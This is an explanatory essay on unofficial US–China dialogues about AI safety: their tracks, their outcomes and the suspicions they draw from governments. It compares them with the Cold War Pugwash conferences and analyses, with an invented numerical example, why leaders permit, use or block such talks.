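# Unofficial and Multi-Stakeholder Dialogues on AI Safety Between Rival States

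## What these dialogues are and why governments distrust them

Unofficial dialogues on AI safety are meetings where scientists, former officials, company staff and think-tank researchers from rival countries discuss the dangers of advanced AI without speaking for their governments. The most prominent ones bring together American and Chinese participants, because the United States and China are among the leaders in building powerful AI and their governments have poor relations. Officials on both sides treat the technology as a strategic contest, but they have let these meetings continue and have sometimes made use of them.

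The conditions in September 2026 were typical for these dialogues. The Trump administration was accusing Chinese companies of stealing from leading American AI models by "distilling" them, or training new models on their answers, and it threatened sanctions. Beijing attacked American limits on chip exports. Yet in the same weeks, specialists from the two countries were meeting often and in private, according to former officials and policy experts in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, had joined several such discussions in Shanghai and Beijing over the summer and called them "very substantive". Later that month the two presidents agreed to set up an official channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set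 up AI safety channel* (2026).

### Tracks and forums

Diplomats sort contacts between rival states into "tracks" by how official they are. Track one means talks between governments, and Washington and Beijing have held few of these on AI. Their first official meeting on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024 (DefenseScoop, *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024). They then held no formal talks for two years, until Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start again (Xiao, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, "China and the US should jointly advance AI safety", 2026). Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing and takes part in unofficial dialogues.

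Track two means unofficial talks between people from rival countries who hold no government post or do not speak for their government. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in their guide for organisers, *International AI safety dialogues*, take the standard definition from a 2015 handbook by the practitioner Jones: "unofficial, informal interaction between members of adversarial groups or nations". The stated purposes are to develop strategies, influence public opinion and organise people and resources "in ways that might help resolve the conflict". This definition fits AI only loosely, because Jones had in mind mostly violent conflicts, often between groups inside one country, whereas people at an AI dialogue are usually trying to prevent an accident that would hurt both sides. Participants may keep close professional contacts with officials, so long as everyone understands that they speak for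 themselves.

The longest-running of these dialogues on AI is between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University, and it focuses on AI and national security. It began in October 2019, according to *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a China Focus essay by the international relations graduate Yaqi Li.

Track 1.5 lies between the two. The talks are unofficial, but officials join them in a personal capacity. The third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue took place in Beijing on 25 August 2026, with AI, trade and political trust on the agenda. The summary in MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) lists Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks. On the American side, it names the Asia Society, a non-profit organisation, but mentions no officials.

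A multi-stakeholder forum brings together governments, companies, scientists and civil society. In UN usage, an "intergovernmental" forum generally means one without companies and civil society, according to R. David Edelman, a former US official who has spent seven years in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). The World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai is a multi-stakeholder forum. President Xi attended it for the first time in July 2026, and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, ran a safety forum there. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, leading Chinese researchers and the UN's technology envoy contributed, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

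### What an unofficial meeting can do

When an official puts a proposal to a rival government, it counts as an offer, and a refusal or a leak can do damage, whereas a professor who raises the same proposal with a colleague over dinner commits nobody. Edelman's account of track two rests on this difference. The participants explore ideas, not policies, and governments keep "total deniability" over the results, so they can say that the meeting did not speak for them and then pick up the parts they like. Edelman adds that governments rely on outsiders because officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions or long studies of every aspect of a problem. Sacks says that participants can also be candid, since they don't have to reach a consensus that will later become public.

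Sarah Beran has described how this works from the government's side. Direct talks between the American and Chinese militaries stopped after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Beran, then the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, told NPR that the administration used track two dialogues to float ideas about the level and topics of resumed talks. Officials then took the results back into formal negotiations, and in 2023 Biden and Xi agreed at their summit in Woodside, California, to restart the military dialogue. The case did not concern AI, and Beran is about to become president of an organisation that runs track two meetings, so she has some interest in their reputation. Her account is still better evidence than most because she was one of the officials using the channel.

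Unofficial meetings can also keep people in touch while official channels are shut. The Brookings–Tsinghua group kept meeting between the Geneva talks and the agreement of May 2026. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series for leading AI scientists from China and the West, held sessions in Venice, Shanghai and London over the same period. In a separate dialogue, CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, hosted four meetings of Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025, according to CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

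Li credits money and sponsorship for the survival of these dialogues when so much else between the two countries ended. Cooperation on climate change depended on backing from presidents and special envoys, and it shrank when Trump withdrew that backing in his first term. Private foundations pay for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, so it loses less when the government changes. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, is more cautious. He told NPR that track twos can "buy time" and prepare the ground, but that they need a level of government support on both sides to work. Both can be right, since a dialogue may survive official indifference and still have nobody in office who wants to hear its conclusions. Some participants say this is roughly their situation with the second Trump administration, which they find less engaged than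 its predecessors.

The remaining function, bringing together people with technical knowledge, is the one most particular to AI. Edelman observes that, unlike nuclear weapons, AI came out of private companies with a lot of help from universities, so no state has a monopoly on the knowledge and official talks can easily miss the people who have it. Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026), drawing on an analysis by Chris McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that at official talks in 2024 Washington sent leading technical experts who set out areas of shared catastrophic risk, while Beijing sent diplomats who spoke mainly about American export controls on chips. Ryan Hass, Edelman's colleague at Brookings and also a former official, calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation. These are American accounts, and a Chinese diplomat might well reply that chips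 were what mattered. In official talks each government picks its own delegation, and the two may not match. The convener of an unofficial dialogue, meaning the organisation that invites participants and sets the rules, can put machine-learning researchers from each side opposite each other, or invite a company. Fu Hongyu of Alibaba's research institute was one of the guests on CISS's podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), which covered how industry can bring first-hand experience to track two.

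### How many dialogues there are

Conveners had used that freedom less than one might expect when Concordia AI surveyed the field in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Most participants were experts in foreign policy and military affairs, and fewer were academic scientists, industry representatives or specialists in related risks such as biosecurity.

The same survey, published in May 2024, gives the best available idea of scale. Concordia AI built a database of track 1.5 and track two dialogues between China and Western countries and found eight since 2022 that focused on AI. Only two of these, including IDAIS, dealt mainly with the safety and governance of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and narrower systems with dangerous abilities. Concordia AI put the number of dialogues on all subjects at more than forty between China and the United States alone.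 The eight include dialogues with European and other Western partners, so dividing one figure by the other would not give a valid percentage. The figures still show that only a small share of the dialogues focused on AI, and that few of those dealt mainly with its gravest risks.

This count includes each dialogue once, however many times it has met. Li reports that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had held twelve rounds by early 2026, with delegations of nearly forty experts, and it would still count as one. The total of eight is also old. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) noted in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* that the number of track two dialogues had risen since 2023, and Xiao wrote in September 2026 that it was still growing.

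### Disloyalty and the rival's channel

One of governments' two complaints about these dialogues is that the participants are disloyal. To a suspicious official, an American who spends three days discussing the dangers of AI with Chinese colleagues looks like either an adversary's helper or a private citizen conducting foreign policy without authority. Guest and colleagues warn organisers that participants can lose their credibility or their careers over either perception. Chinese participants run the same risk at home.

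The other complaint is that the rival's experts pose as independent while carrying their government's messages, or come to learn what the other side can build. Organisers also take the danger of leaks seriously. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which also published the guide by Guest and colleagues, identifies two kinds of leak: spreading knowledge of how to build AI with more offensive or dual-use capability, and revealing how capable a country's existing systems are.

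These complaints are hard to answer because of the same features that make unofficial meetings useful. If no official is present and nobody may report who said what, a participant accused of saying too much cannot easily prove otherwise. Warmer relations between leaders do not remove the suspicion. When Trump and Xi met on very friendly terms in Shenzhen in November 2026, the chief executive of the American chip maker Nvidia had just resigned over a scandal with an alleged Chinese spy, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported.

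The complaint about channels has some basis in how the two countries are organized. Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to be closer to their government, on average, than American participants, because the Chinese state has more influence over universities and companies and is more involved in developing advanced AI. Their example is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which develops leading models, receives money from the central and municipal governments, and has no clear American counterpart. Soviet scientists at the unofficial arms control meetings of the Cold War had a similar relationship with their state. Li writes that a Western researcher's doubt about whether a Chinese co-author is offering independent analysis or a directed message has a practical effect on which joint projects are feasible.

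This closeness also has an advantage, since a Chinese expert with good access at home can carry an idea to decision-makers. The American participants have ties to government too. Edelman and Hass both served in government, and DefenseScoop described the experts from both countries who met in Thailand in May 2024, while the official envoys were in Geneva, as having close government ties. The two sides differ only in degree, but the difference still affects how each should listen. When a Chinese participant says something unusual, the listener often cannot tell whether it is a personal opinion or an idea the government is testing.

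### Five levels of outcome

The claimed results of these dialogues range from better understanding among participants to a part in agreements between presidents. They can usefully be compared by how far each reached beyond the participants.

| Level | What has to have happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | People from both sides met and could meet again | The rounds of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue |
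| Shared terms | Both sides wrote down what they mean by the same words | The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024 |
| Agreed text | Participants from both sides published a joint statement | The IDAIS statement of March 2024 on red lines, AI behaviours or uses that must never be allowed |
| Adoption by a government | A government took an idea into its policy, its law or an agreement | The agreement between Biden and Xi in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
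| Changed conduct | An army, agency or company acts differently from before | A military that rewrote its launch procedures would qualify |

A result does not automatically move from one level to the next. The glossary, for example, remains at the level of shared terms. Li considers it more precise than anything the US government has produced on AI terminology, but finds no mechanism for feeding its definitions into the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards body.

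For adoption and any later outcome, it is also hard to show that the dialogue played a part. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in track two talks on military AI, told NPR that the nuclear agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" at that level. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, likewise credits track two statements with informing later official negotiations. Shanahan's first-hand account is worth considering, but both governments had their own reasons to want human control over nuclear weapons, and one cannot tell from the agreement alone where the idea came from.

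Evidence of changed conduct is the hardest to find. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If his account is right, the idea has reached two heads of state, but it does not show whether any commander in either country now acts differently.

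## The Cold War precedent: the Pugwash scientists

Scientists who met across the Iron Curtain to discuss nuclear weapons faced the same two complaints from the start. Their meetings, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, began with the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, a public appeal that the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out in London on 9 July 1955. In it, eleven scientists, nine of them Nobel Prize winners, warned that the hydrogen bomb endangered the human race and called on scientists to "assemble in conference". Two years later, twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including four from the Soviet Union, met in the fishing village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia, Canada. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), the introduction to a collection of national histories drawn from the archives, reports that some 430 scientists had attended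 at least one conference by 1967.

The organisers ended up in Pugwash because of money. Four days after the manifesto, Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland industrialist born in the village, wrote to Russell and offered to pay for a conference if it took place at his lodge there. Russell's circle rejected this condition, and also turned down the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, who wanted the scientists to meet in Monte Carlo. They planned to meet in New Delhi in January 1957, but the Suez Crisis made travel too uncertain, and they went back to Eaton. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse 2020) tells this story in detail. That July, Eaton's hostess and future wife wrote to her father, "We have met the Soviets and they are ours" (*Anne Eaton on 1957 conference*).

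### Invitations and rules

From December 1957 a Continuing Committee ran the conferences. Its first members were Russell, the British physicists Cecil Powell and Joseph Rotblat, the American biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch and the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn. In 1958 it grew to nine, with three members each from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. The committee chose the place, the programme and the guests. It relied on personal recommendations for invitations, and a scientist who attended one year was not entitled to an invitation the next.

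The American and British organisers tried to invite Western scientists from both left and right, including some with friends in government. This made their claim of neutrality more believable and gave them access to official circles. Some people excluded themselves. The physicist Eric Burhop, who had helped to plan the first conference, stepped back because he feared his left-wing record would damage it. *Taking a Stand* (Nickerson, 2013) found that others thought scientists should not take a public political stand at all.

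The meetings usually lasted three to five days, with papers circulated in advance. Participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which let them use what they heard but not reveal who had said it. The committee set aside small rooms for private conversations and organized evening banquets, concerts and walks. In *Leo Szilard: The First Pugwash*, an account he drafted in August 1957, Szilard singled out the informal talks, where a participant could answer with a frown or a smile instead of words.

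When journalists pestered participants at a 1959 meeting in Baden, near Vienna, the organisers came up with the phrase "Private but not secret!" They kept the press out but sent the proceedings to heads of state and everyone who had attended a conference. Conveners could do the same today, because a government finds it harder to accuse a group of plotting when the group has already sent it its proceedings.

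The organisers often claimed that scientists shared a common language and could set aside national loyalties during discussions. Kraft and Sachse call these claims myths, because participants postured along national lines at every meeting, especially during crises. But they think the myths helped by giving people a reason to come, and to return after a bad session. Some participants did trust each other. Many of the founders were physicists of roughly the same age who had known each other, or each other's work, before the war. Rotblat and Rabinowitch also became close to Aleksandr Topchiev, a Soviet chemist on the committee.

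### The Soviet side

The Soviet state chose its participants for their political reliability, briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterwards. Topchiev and Skobeltsyn belonged to the Soviet elite and had direct links to the Kremlin. A KGB translator, Vladimir Pavlichenko, accompanied them to meetings. His presence limited what they could say, so a Western colleague who wanted a franker conversation had to take them for a walk. In the same collection, Gordon Barrett finds similar state control in China, and Doubravka Olšáková finds it in Czechoslovakia.

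Yet this control also made the Soviet participants useful. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength". In a centralised dictatorship, a scientist could say little against official policy but could reach the people who made it. American and British scientists could criticise their governments freely, but for years hardly anyone in those governments listened. The Western organisers knowingly accepted the limits on Soviet scientists because these scientists offered insight into the Kremlin and possibly a way to reach it. Guest and colleagues likewise think that state ties should not be a reason to exclude Chinese participants from AI dialogues.

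The two sides also wanted different things from the conferences. In 1959 the organisers surveyed 35,000 scientists around the world. In the Soviet Union 83 percent replied, and the overwhelming majority wanted large open meetings to influence public opinion. In the West only 20 percent replied, and most of them preferred small meetings on particular problems. The Soviet Academy of Sciences ran the Soviet part of the survey and probably evaluated it too, so the answers may reflect official policy more than private opinion. But Moscow did see Pugwash as one of several "peace-loving" movements to support in public, while Rabinowitch wanted a quiet channel between governments.

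### Cyrus Eaton

Eaton was the sole funder of the first two conferences. For the third, in Austria in 1958, the organisers found public money, and about a dozen donors gave $24,000 for the Americans' travel, including $10,000 from Eaton. He also lent the organisers his office. His assistant Betty Royon and her staff processed nearly 1,000 pages of material at the second conference alone. The organisers held the July 1959 meeting in Baden without his help, and Rotblat thought it was less effective because it lacked proper organisation. They met at Eaton's lodge again a month later.

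Eaton's publicity did more harm than any conditions he set on his money. He held other retreats at his lodge under the Pugwash name, and few journalists distinguished them from the scientists' conferences. He praised the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in interviews, and on national television he compared American surveillance with the Gestapo. In September 1958 he visited Moscow at Khrushchev's invitation, published a front-page article in *Pravda* and travelled straight to the Austrian conference, where he insisted on giving one of the closing speeches. In May 1960, the day after walking out of a summit in Paris and insulting President Eisenhower, Khrushchev kept his plane waiting so that he could chat with the Eatons in front of the cameras. Eaton accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in Pugwash that July.

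The American scientists feared people at home would take them for Eaton's puppets. Rabinowitch had been complaining about Eaton's "drum beating" since 1957. In 1960 the committee removed Royon from her administrative role, and it later tried to change the name of the conferences, without much success. In October 1960 its three American members published a letter in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch edited. They wrote that Eaton had neither started the conferences nor chosen their topics, and that from then on he could attend only as a guest and could not pay for anything. The Soviet members had been less worried. Topchiev thought a good press officer could correct the wrong impressions.

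Independence from Eaton left Pugwash short of money. Rotblat recalled that for many years it "was run on a shoestring", and the historian Paul Rubinson judged that it was nearly always close to insolvency, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*. Anti-Communism made the shortage worse because American funders preferred less controversial causes. Guest and colleagues now advise organisers to seek non-partisan funding. Eaton's case suggests that a convener should also agree with a donor in advance on who may speak to the press and who may use the dialogue's name.

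Histories by insiders should be read with some caution here. In his account of the Austrian conference, Rotblat thanks the Eatons for their support and lists them as guests but, as Sachse points out, omits Eaton's closing speech.

### Accusations at home

Members of Congress targeted Eaton first. In May 1958, after his television interview, Francis Walter, the chairman of the House Committee on Un-American Activities, announced that he would summon him to testify. Eaton was eager to appear, and most newspapers defended his right to speak, but the summons never came. Critics also accused him of breaking the Logan Act, a 1799 law, still in force, that forbids private citizens to deal with foreign governments in order to defeat American policy. Senator Thomas Dodd of the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee threatened him with it in 1960. Eaton believed that the FBI and the CIA were watching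 participants and feeding the press false stories, such as the claim that the Austrian physicist Hans Thirring was a Soviet agent.

Visas also caused friction. Some Soviet visitors could not get permission to travel beyond the United Nations headquarters in New York, so Eaton held dinners for them in the city. In September 1960 he told a news agency that the next conference would take place in Moscow because the State Department would not admit physicists from Communist China. The American committee members wrote instead that they had not looked into an American venue, and that their Soviet colleagues had offered Moscow because every earlier conference had been in the West.

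Fear of an accusation probably did more damage than any investigation. The committee had planned the Moscow conference for April 1960 but moved it to September because it could not find enough Americans who were, in the words of its notes, "favourable to Pugwash ideas and well in with government as well". As the presidential campaign then grew more bitter, several Americans who had accepted withdrew. Jerome Wiesner, a professor at MIT who expected to advise John F. Kennedy if he won, told Topchiev that scientists who went to Moscow "might be attacked at home". He also thought that the chemist Linus Pauling should stay away, because Pauling had refused to tell Dodd's subcommittee who had helped him with a petition against nuclear tests. Topchiev's assurance that the Soviet Union held Pugwash in the highest regard made the Americans more nervous.

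The committee put the conference off until the end of November, after the election, because unequal delegations would have given critics in Washington an easy target. Sachse suggests that a meeting in April might have helped make the Paris summit a success. This seems doubtful, since the summit collapsed over an American spy plane.

The suspicion continued after Kennedy's advisers began to attend. In October 1964, the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964) examined Soviet attempts to influence the conferences. This was a fair subject, because Moscow did see Pugwash as a way to advance its interests. The Western organisers knew this and tried to guard against it, even using the word "peace" carefully because many people in the West heard it as Soviet propaganda. The Communist side had doubts too. Khrushchev complained that Pugwash only talked, while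 the people who made American decisions were elsewhere.

British officials at first regarded the conferences as "communist front gatherings". For the Moscow conference, however, they asked John Cockcroft, the head of the atomic research programme, to put together a reliable team. By 1962, according to Sachse, the Foreign Office was trying to influence who went and what they said. A convener who interests a government in a dialogue may therefore have to defend the dialogue's independence against that government.

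### The test ban of 1963

Supporters of Pugwash most often point to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Wiesner linked the scientists to the leaders. He went to Moscow in November 1960 with the economist Walt Rostow, and both soon became advisers to President Kennedy. Sachse credits them with the first contact between the future administration and the Soviet government. Through Pugwash, Wiesner also got to know Evgenii Fedorov, who had led the Soviet experts at the official test ban talks in Geneva in 1958. Other American advisers, including the physicists Hans Bethe and Isidor Rabi, attended later conferences in Vermont, Cambridge and London. In Sachse's view, these contacts kept the effort to stop testing alive through the crises over Berlin and Cuba and contributed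 to the treaty.

Her account shows that the right people met several times before the treaty, but it does not identify a proposal that one side took from a conference and a leader then adopted. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth goes further and describes Pugwash as a source of new ideas behind both the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

Khrushchev had his own reasons to want a ban, including his hope of moving resources from the military to the economy. He stopped Soviet tests unilaterally in March 1958, against the wishes of his generals and of most scientists in his nuclear programme. Pugwash was holding only its second conference that month, so it can hardly have given him the idea. The American editor Norman Cousins was another unofficial link between Kennedy and Khrushchev, carrying messages between them from October 1962 to August 1963. Allen Pietrobon argues that Cousins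 played an important part in the breakthrough. If Pietrobon is right, a single trusted messenger may have done more in those months than a conference could have.

Rubinson's objection is more serious. He thinks scientists on both sides, including those at Pugwash, helped preserve the logic of nuclear deterrence and make a complete test ban impossible. The treaty left underground tests legal, and how to monitor them was the technical problem that had occupied negotiators in 1960. So even if the contacts helped the leaders reach an agreement, the experts had not solved the problem where their knowledge mattered most.

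### Missile defence and the theory of expert communities

Some credit the Pugwash scientists with helping to bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. The argument for the treaty was that a country facing a strong defence would build more missiles to overwhelm it, so both sides would spend more and be less safe. By their account, American participants argued this with Soviet colleagues over several years in the 1960s, until some of them accepted it and took it home. Part of this discussion took place in a smaller group that grew out of Pugwash, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group. Bernd Kubbig, who studied both groups in 1996, called the Pugwash scientists "icebreakers".

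But President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, also put the argument directly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Kosygin rejected it, though his government changed its mind in the next five years. Soviet scientists may have persuaded it, but the cost of missile defences, doubts about whether they would work and the American decision to build a system are also plausible explanations. The scientists' main contribution may have been to make the argument familiar in Moscow before the leaders had a reason to accept it.

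In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas developed the idea of the "epistemic community", a network of professionals with recognised expertise on a policy question. In his theory, governments turn to such people when they face a technical problem they do not understand, and when experts in rival countries already agree, their governments receive similar advice. Emmanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear arms control and described Pugwash as a kind of "switchboard" through which people made and kept connections. Kraft and Sachse think the theory only partly fits Pugwash. The organisation was also a channel for messages and a place where governments sent their own people, and its members disagreed about a great deal.

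The theory is also hard to test, because participants preferred to speak face to face or by telephone, and many government records remain classified. Kraft and Sachse ask whether a remark counts as influence if someone repeats it to a third person and it later comes up among senior officials. They suggest paying less attention to this kind of influence and taking the survival of Pugwash as a sign of its usefulness. By September 2002 it had held more than 275 meetings, according to the Nobel Prize website's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*. Survival is weak evidence, however, since organisations can outlive their usefulness. The Nobel Peace Prize that Pugwash shared with Rotblat in 1995 shows that it had a high reputation, but not that it changed a treaty.

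People close to the conferences tend to be either more confident that they changed policy or less interested in the question. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb*, a sympathetic account, claims that quiet conversations there "influenced the course of history". According to *Reflections 1957-2003*, Adams, who had taken part from the beginning, was asked in 1995 which encounters had changed policy and replied that this was not the way to put the question. On the evidence so far, Pugwash clearly established contact between the two sides and produced an agreed text, the Vienna Declaration of 1958. Whether any government adopted its ideas is still disputed.

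### Where the comparison with AI fails

Guest and colleagues cite nuclear arms control as a reason to hope that networks of experts can help states cooperate on AI. The Pugwash scientists, however, only had to persuade governments, because governments owned the bombs and decided whether to test them. Private companies lead the work on advanced AI, so an official who accepts an idea from a dialogue must still get companies to follow it. A company scientist who accepts the idea must consider competitors.

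Including company staff creates a further difficulty, because knowledge of how to make AI safe overlaps with knowledge of how to make it powerful. Rotblat worked in radiation biology and Rabinowitch in biophysics, fields far from weapons design, and they could discuss the dangers of fallout without teaching anyone to build a bomb. A method that makes an AI model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, including to an army, and a researcher who explains how he tests for a dangerous ability may reveal that his model has it. The difference is one of degree, since Bethe and Cockcroft knew many nuclear secrets, but participants in an AI dialogue can run into this problem in an ordinary technical discussion.

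Verification, or checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, is also less developed for AI. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive material that other countries can detect, and one underground shakes the earth, so negotiators in 1960 could argue about how small an underground test their instruments would miss. An outsider may be able to see a large data centre, but not which model its owner is training there or what safety tests the model has passed. Guest and colleagues list the tracking of large computing clusters among the measures that a dialogue could discuss, but this would be only a first step. Before rivals can check an agreement, AI experts have to work out much of the method, for systems that change far more in a year than a warhead did.

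## Why leaders permit, use or block a dialogue

Experts can only work on problems such as verification if their governments let them meet, and leaders often decide this for reasons that have little to do with AI. Leaders can permit a dialogue by leaving it alone, or use it by having officials pass ideas to the participants and read what they report back. They can also easily block it. Their officials can refuse a visa, restrict a visitor's travel, as the United States did with some Soviet visitors in Eaton's day, or let a university know that they would prefer its professor not attend.

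### What a leader gains and what it costs

The most obvious gain from a dialogue is information about the rival. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, argued in July 2026 that talking gives Americans "visibility into where China is going" with AI (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She then asked whether they wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chu meant talks with Chinese officials, but her argument also applies to unofficial meetings. This is awkward for the organizers of those meetings, because a Chinese security official who read her argument would have a good reason to stop Chinese scientists from attending.

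A leader can also use a dialogue to test an idea with little risk, as Biden's officials did before the military talks resumed. Supporting dialogue can also make a government look like a responsible power without requiring it to change any policy. After the Washington summit of September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone, and in the same answer called for the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

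Leaders who hold a summit also need something to announce. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied AI talks with China as a fellow at the research centre GovAI, writes that either side may want a dialogue just to add an item to an otherwise contentious summit document. The September summit fits this description fairly well, since it produced the channel for AI incidents but, according to CBS News, no major breakthroughs. An official who has to fill such a document at short notice will welcome a proposal that experts from both countries have already worked through.

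A leader has to weigh these gains against the risks of leaks, of looking soft, and of making concessions merely to get talks or keep them. When Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change, and a government that badly wants such talks back may be tempted to offer something in return. In an interview in Beijing in May 2026, Trump said that he was holding back a $12 billion arms package for Taiwan and called it "a very good negotiating chip" (Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026)). He did not connect the weapons with AI, but the remark shows how much a leader who prizes the relationship could give away. An unofficial dialogue is less useful for this kind of pressure, because a government that has disowned the meeting loses less if its rival cancels it.

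### Two-level games and the advantage of hawks

In a 1988 article, *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam described a leader who negotiates abroad as sitting at two tables at once. The foreign government is at one table, and at the other are the legislators, officials, companies and party rivals whose support the leader needs at home. Putnam called the agreements that the people at home would accept the "win-set". Two leaders can reach an agreement only where their win-sets overlap, so a deal they both privately want will fail if either cannot win enough support for it at home.

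A small win-set makes agreement less likely, but it can help a leader bargain, because he can truthfully say that his people will not let him go further. Divisions in Washington seem to have had a similar effect in November 2026. Beijing held off retaliating after the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, explained that American agencies have "different practices" and that China was waiting patiently for Washington to decide (The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*).

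Unofficial dialogues are useful because neither leader knows exactly what terms the other could win support for at home, and asking directly would alert critics in the leader's own country. Experts can first look for terms that both leaders could win support for. But they may misjudge this, since a professor who favours cooperation is not a good guide to what a hostile legislature will accept.

Some leaders can approach a rival at less political risk at home than others. President Nixon had built his career on opposing Communism, so he could visit Mao's China in 1972 with less fear that Americans would call him weak. Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi argued in 1998 that this happens because voters know less about foreign affairs than their leader does. When a dove proposes conciliation, voters cannot tell whether the situation calls for it or whether he would have proposed it anyway. When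 a hawk proposes it, they have more reason to believe the situation calls for it.

Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested the idea with a series of survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019). Respondents were more willing to support a rapprochement with an enemy if a hawkish leader started it, and the hawk kept this advantage even when the attempt failed. Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz studied arms control treaties in *The Ratification Premium* (2018) and argued that dovish American presidents had to concede more to win the Senate's approval, typically extra military spending. This research concerns American voters and senators, so it provides little evidence about Xi, whose critics are inside the Communist Party.

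To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a dialogue is worth 3 to a leader whether or not it stays secret, but he would lose 5 if it became public and his opponents attacked him for it. His expected result is then 3 − 5p, where p is the probability of exposure.

| Invented case | Gain | Loss if exposed | Probability of exposure | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with a leaky dialogue | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
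| Same leader, discreet dialogue | 3 | 5 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Hawk with a leaky dialogue | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Leader who sees little to gain | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |

The first leader is better off without a dialogue if the probability of exposure is above 0.6. The hawk gets as much from a leaky dialogue as the first leader gets from a discreet one, because exposure hurts him less. For the leader in the last row, discretion only raises the payoff to zero, so a convener who wants his support has to offer him something more useful.

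The example leaves out the extra damage a meeting may do when it comes out if it looks hidden. If secrecy lowered the probability to 0.2 but raised the loss from 5 to 12.5, the first leader would be back at 0.5. The Pugwash organisers' rule of "Private but not secret!" avoids this problem.

### Trump

Trump ought to have the hawk's advantage, since he boasts of a 100 percent tariff on Chinese cars and few voters would suspect him of going easy on Beijing. Some of his officials seem to share it. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official and an architect of the National Defense Strategy in both Trump administrations, said in December 2026 that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" and could "potentially bargain and make a deal of some kind" (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). A Democratic official might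 have faced more criticism for saying this.

Trump has said repeatedly that he sees little to gain from cooperating with China on AI. When Fox News asked him in May 2026 about guardrails agreed with China, he said there could be some, but that the two countries were competing and "it really doesn't work that way too much". When several company leaders called for slower development in September, he replied that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). At the end of that month he promised never to "stifle" the technology, and said he had not wanted to do anything with China because America was leading (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*).

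Domestic politics push Trump in the same direction. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said on television that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Trump himself has also endorsed the old complaint about disloyalty. In September he called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and said that people who attacked AI were playing into the hands of others who did not want it to succeed, who "could also be China" (Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*). American scientists considering attending a dialogue have reason to worry about that remark.

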